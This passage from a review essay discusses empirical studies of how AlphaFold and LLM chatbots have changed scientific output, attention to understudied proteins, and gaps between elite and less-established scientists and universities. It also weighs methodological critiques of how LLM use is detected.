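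The effect may also change as AI improves. In models by the economist Joshua Gans, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises, moderately capable AI makes it easier to fill gaps between known results, so scientists do more incremental work. They turn to more novel research only when AI is sufficiently capable. Most of the period that Hao and colleagues studied came before chatbots, so the narrowing they found may not continue. The scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed in 2026 reported both a tilt toward safer questions and more insights from other fields.

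### What biologists studied after AlphaFold

AlphaFold offers a better test, which Hill and Stein (2026) used in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. Of about 570,000 proteins in a curated database, only 8% had a structure from laboratory experiments before AlphaFold's predictions came out in July 2021. AlphaFold added little for those proteins, but it supplied the first structures for the rest.

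Hill and Stein counted papers on questions such as what the proteins do and how they affect disease, leaving out papers that report structures. Before AlphaFold, research on proteins with and without a known structure had grown at similar rates. Afterwards, research on those without one rose by 16 to 25% relative to the others, depending on the counting method, and by 35 to 40% in 2024 alone. By then, papers on these proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold. Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research, though that estimate is imprecise.

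This is stronger causal evidence than a comparison of AI papers with other papers. Attention remains very uneven, though, because proteins with a known structure started with 9 to 18 times more papers each than proteins without one. If one protein has 10 papers a year and another has 1, a 40% increase raises the second to 1.4 papers a year.

Two studies of laboratory structures disagree more directly. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) tracked 245,396 structures in the Protein Data Bank and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2 came out. The decline stopped mainly among studies that cited AlphaFold2 and proteins for which it made confident predictions. Papers that build on structures also focused more on understudied human genes.

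Mohnen and Gans (2026) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*. They compared proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold2 could predict with confidence. AlphaFold2 led laboratories to deposit 41% more structures of fully covered proteins, and further structures of those already in the archive rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and the proteins that were newly solved tended to be close relatives of solved ones. Laboratories produced more structures of known proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules, but fewer structures with novel folds. Mohnen and Gans worry that future AI systems will have less varied data to learn from.

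Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. A biologist who can download a predicted structure has less reason to determine it in the laboratory and can start studying what the protein does. First structures would then stay flat, as Mohnen and Gans found, while other research on the protein grows, as Hill and Stein found. Sun and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with Mohnen and Gans's, since both studied laboratory structures. Sun and colleagues followed the whole field over time, so something else that changed around 2021 could have contributed to their result. Mohnen and Gans compared proteins with one another, so they would miss any increase that affected all proteins equally.

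AlphaFold seems to have broadened biology overall while narrowing some of its experiments. A biologist who works on an obscure protein now has a structure to start from, which removes one disadvantage of studying it. But we can't tell from counts of papers per protein who wrote the additional papers. They may come from biologists who had worked on neglected proteins for years, or from large laboratories that began studying them once the structures were free.

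## Who gained when AlphaFold and chatbots arrived

Two studies of AlphaFold's effects on scientists and universities seem at first to conflict. *The Impacts of AI at Scale* (Yu, 2026) found that AlphaFold2 widened the citation gap between highly cited and less-cited researchers. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) found that lower-ranked universities gained a larger share of protein papers in top journals.

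Yu used difference-in-differences to compare structural biologists, who traditionally worked out protein structures by experiment, with life scientists in other fields. AlphaFold2 did not change how many papers structural biologists published. But their new projects received 10% more citations, their publications in high-impact journals rose by 4%, and they moved away from their earlier lines of research. Because Yu compared whole fields, these averages avoid the selection effect that can bias comparisons between adopters and non-adopters.

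Highly cited scientists were twice as likely as less-cited ones to incorporate AlphaFold2 successfully into their research. They probably also had more money and staff, so this doesn't show that their skill made the difference. It is still better evidence than the preprint MIT disowned that leading scientists gain more from AI, although it concerns citations and not discoveries.

Yu also found that protein-structure papers had lead authors with more years of experience, on average, after AlphaFold2 arrived. Perhaps the easier structures, on which a beginner might have started a career, were no longer enough for a paper. Or junior scientists may have chosen other questions, which need not have hurt their careers.

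Divakaruni and colleagues counted the papers that the 500 leading universities in biomedicine published in 17 top journals. They sorted the universities into four groups that had each produced a quarter of those papers between 2013 and 2018. The top group contained 12 universities and the bottom one 364. In structural biology, the bottom group's share rose from just over 24% to nearly 29% within two years of the first AlphaFold, and to 30% by 2023. The top two groups each fell to around 22%. Even then, the average university in the top group had about 22 times the share of the average one in the bottom group.

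The timing makes it doubtful that AlphaFold caused most of this rise. Divakaruni and colleagues date the effect from 2019, just after the first AlphaFold won a prediction contest, but Hill and Stein note that scientists did not consider that version good enough to replace experiments. Many papers published in 2019 must have reported work that began before the contest. Nearly five of the six percentage points came before AlphaFold2's predictions were public. The main analysis also does not identify which papers used AlphaFold.

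The results for other protein research are more convincing. The bottom group's share there did not change after the 2018 version, but rose from 26% to 30% in the two years after AlphaFold2. Shares stayed the same in less prestigious protein journals and in research on other subjects in top journals, so lower-ranked universities were not simply improving at everything. The pandemic, which drew many laboratories to the proteins of one virus, could still have contributed to the rise.

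Yu and Divakaruni and colleagues can both be right, since Yu compared people and Divakaruni and colleagues compared universities. A university outside the elite may gain because its best-known structural biologist takes up AlphaFold2 while a less-cited colleague does not. That would narrow the gap between universities but widen the gap between the two colleagues.

### Chatbots and the number of papers

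Chatbots help most obviously with writing, so they might help scientists who find writing in English slow. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv, which is strongest in physics, mathematics and computer science; bioRxiv, which covers biology; and SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

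To detect LLM use, researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. They used the differences to estimate how much of a later abstract an LLM had probably written. They counted a scientist as an adopter from the month this estimate first exceeded a chosen threshold for one of the scientist's abstracts. Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN relative to that of similar non-adopters.

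Among scientists who adopted an LLM, those with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest increases in papers posted, from 43% on arXiv to 89% on bioRxiv and SSRN. Those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained between 24% on arXiv and 46% on SSRN. If an economist in Seoul who posts 2 papers a year on SSRN and one in Chicago who posts 3 both adopted an LLM and gained at these rates, they would post about 3.8 and 4.4, and the ratio between them would fall from 1.5 to 1.2.

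Names and addresses are only a rough guide to a scientist's native language. The detector also analyzes only abstracts, cannot identify which co-author used the LLM, and misses people who heavily edit the LLM's text. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge these limits of the detector and say they have not shown cause and effect.

A more technical problem probably makes the increases too large. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, pointed out that the month before a scientist's first flagged abstract contains no flagged abstract, by definition. Scientists are likelier to avoid a flag in a month when they post little, so that month tends to be a poor one. Kusumegi and colleagues used it as the baseline, which makes an ordinary month afterwards look like an improvement. If a scientist's output varies randomly around a steady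 average and the detector flags a share *p* of papers, the false increase is:

1 / (1 − p) − 1

That is 11% if the detector flags 10% of papers and 43% if it flags 30%. Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv analysis and found an average increase of about 43%. They then replaced the detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find", and the increase was about 45%. When they flagged papers at random, it was about 35%.

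In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied that the bias is real but explains only part of the increase. They compared the real detector with one that flagged papers at random at the same rate, about 15%, and output after "adoption" was about 13% higher with the real detector. In another test, scientists flagged in 2023 posted 17% to 25% more papers in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, depending on the threshold. That test has no comparison group, so a general rise in posting could explain some of the increase. Their most conservative comparison, which includes future adopters in the control group, gives an increase of about 7%.

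An increase of 7% to 25% is therefore more believable than one of 36% to 60%, and closer to the roughly 10% that Hao and colleagues found for older AI tools in a matched comparison. The difference between language groups remains uncertain because the false increase grows with the share of papers flagged. A group that uses LLMs more would therefore appear to gain more even if the tools helped everyone equally. The reply retests the overall increase but not this difference.

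Scientists in non-English-speaking countries seem to have taken up LLMs faster. *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) analysed the full text of more than two million biomedical papers. Between 2021 and 2024, the estimated share of AI-generated sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking ones. It also rose faster at lower-ranked institutions and in papers whose corresponding authors, who usually oversee the project, were junior or had fewer publications and citations. If LLMs raise output, this pattern of adoption should narrow gaps.

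Preprints include papers that journals never accept. In *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2026) counted peer-reviewed articles by 107,418 economists, psychologists and other social scientists. They classed scientists as AI-assisted if a set of 12 words became more common in their titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release. They chose the 12 from 65 words that earlier studies had linked to chatbots, keeping those whose use had at least tripled between 2021 and 2025.

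By 2025, the output of AI-assisted writers had risen 72% relative to matched colleagues. The increase was 97% in countries whose languages are distant from English, such as China and Japan, and 57% in English-speaking countries. Scientists within seven years of their first publication gained 82%, and more senior ones gained 64%. Men and women gained about equally. The average prestige of the journals in which AI-assisted writers published rose by only about 1%.

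This method does not rely on a baseline month, but it shares a bias with Hao and colleagues' definition of an adopter. Scientists who publish more after 2022 have more chances to use one of the 12 words, so the 72% is probably too high as well. The differences between groups may partly reflect how often each group uses the words.

### Recognition when everyone writes well

Writing more papers brings little advantage if editors and readers discount them. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of each preprint's abstract by sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether the preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a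 machine-learning conference.

Complex prose used to be a crude sign of careful work, but it now takes little effort to produce. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers may instead rely more on "author pedigree and institutional affiliation". A scientist in Seoul could then write as fluently as one in Chicago and still lose out because of where they work. This is a prediction, since they did not measure whether reviewers had started giving more weight to famous universities.

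Their evidence on reading and citing is more encouraging for little-known scientists. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing began opening less-cited papers, compared with people who came through Google. Authors who adopted LLMs also cited slightly newer work that was no more famous than what they had cited before. These findings count a little against the fear that chatbots will strengthen the Matthew effect by recommending the same famous papers to everyone.

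In *Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI?*, Khan, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied computer science articles published between 2021 and January 2025. They concluded that authors in the "Global East", mostly Asia, adopted AI more readily, but that Western authors gained more citations for the same shift towards AI-like writing. The evidence for the first claim is thin, because the regional difference in the shift was about 2% of a standard deviation. Their detector also classified about half of the papers from before ChatGPT as AI-written, so it is an unreliable measure of who was using a chatbot.

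### A randomised experiment on AI feedback

Random assignment removes the main problem with all these studies, which is that scientists choose whether to use AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 15,542 new arXiv preprints to receive LLM feedback and 15,478 to receive none, across 150 fields and 133 countries and regions. The feedback, emailed to the papers' authors, included a review, alternative titles and a grammar check. The same system produced all the feedback, so skill at writing prompts played no part.

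Authors who received feedback posted 12.55% more revisions in the following month. Revisions are rare, so this was about five extra revisions per thousand papers. Among authors who had shown little sign of LLM use before, the average estimated share of LLM text in abstracts over the next year was 15.0% for those who received feedback and 14.2% for the control group.

The increase in revisions was concentrated among authors with fewer advantages:

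| Group | Increase in revisions |
|---|---|
| No author in a country where English is an official language | 19.9% |
| Authors earlier in their careers | 18.9% |
| Authors with a lower h-index, a measure of papers and citations | 20.2% |
| Papers with fewer references | 26.4% |

The estimates for the opposite groups were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. That is weaker evidence of a difference than it appears, because one group's result can be significant and another's not even when the true effects are similar. The language division is also rough. English is an official language in Kenya and India, so a paper from Nairobi is grouped with one from London.

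The experiment gives good evidence that AI feedback prompts some scientists to revise their papers, but it doesn't show whether the revised papers were better or their authors got more citations or jobs. The control group received no email, so some authors may have revised only because the message reminded them of their paper. But the estimates include authors who never opened the feedback, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

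### Economists with and without research assistants

Most of these studies examine whether chatbots help people write, but *Equalizing or Polarizing?*, by Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang, examines the advantage of having a research assistant. The University of Michigan lists it as Jiang's job-market paper for 2026–27. It combines publication records from the National Bureau of Economic Research, signs of AI-assisted writing and a survey of 227 academic economists. According to EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* (2026), the paper found only weak evidence that AI raised the average economist's output of working papers. But greater exposure to AI was associated with a smaller output gap between economists with and without research assistants, and a larger gap between senior and junior economists.

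Junior economists used AI more heavily than senior economists and were more likely to use agents. Jiang and Wang therefore attribute the wider seniority gap to differences in what people gained from AI, not in who used it.

This seems to contradict the larger gains for early-career scientists that Filimonovic and colleagues found. The studies could disagree partly because they measure the gap differently. If a junior scientist who publishes 2 papers a year gains 82% and a senior one who publishes 4 gains 64%, their output rises to about 3.6 and 6.6 papers. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.8, but the difference grows from 2 papers to 2.9. The samples also differ, since the Bureau's authors are a more select group than social scientists in general.

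In Jiang and Wang's model, AI makes it easier to carry out research, which helps people with less support, and it raises the value of accumulated expertise. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how both can happen. Suppose that economists can publish only as many papers as they have good ideas for and time to carry out, and that AI lets anyone carry out six projects a year:

| | Good ideas a year | Projects they can carry out without AI | Papers without AI | Papers with AI |
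|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, with assistant | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Senior, no assistant | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Junior, no assistant | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

AI closes the gap between the senior economist with assistants and the one without, because the work assistants do is no longer scarce. It opens a gap between the senior and junior economists without assistants. They used to publish equally, but ideas now limit how much each can publish.

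Economists who have assistants do not seem to be giving them up. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, compared working papers by the same economist and found that economists thanked about 0.55 more assistants by name on papers where they disclosed AI use, against an average of 0.83 on other papers. The papers with disclosures were also longer, mostly in their appendices. Economists may be using the time AI saves to attempt larger projects, which would preserve some of the advantage of having an assistant. But they may also disclose AI use more often on their most ambitious papers, and acknowledgements don't show how many hours an assistant worked. They also don't show whether the assistant still learns to build a data set or mostly checks code that AI wrote, which matters because assistants often become economists.

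In Jiang and Wang's model, gaps can narrow at first and then widen if AI gets better at conceptual work. That would make sense if experts can tell good suggestions from bad ones and novices can't. But AI might also supply what novices lack. In the example, if AI gave the junior economist three more good ideas a year and the senior ones none, all three would publish six papers each.
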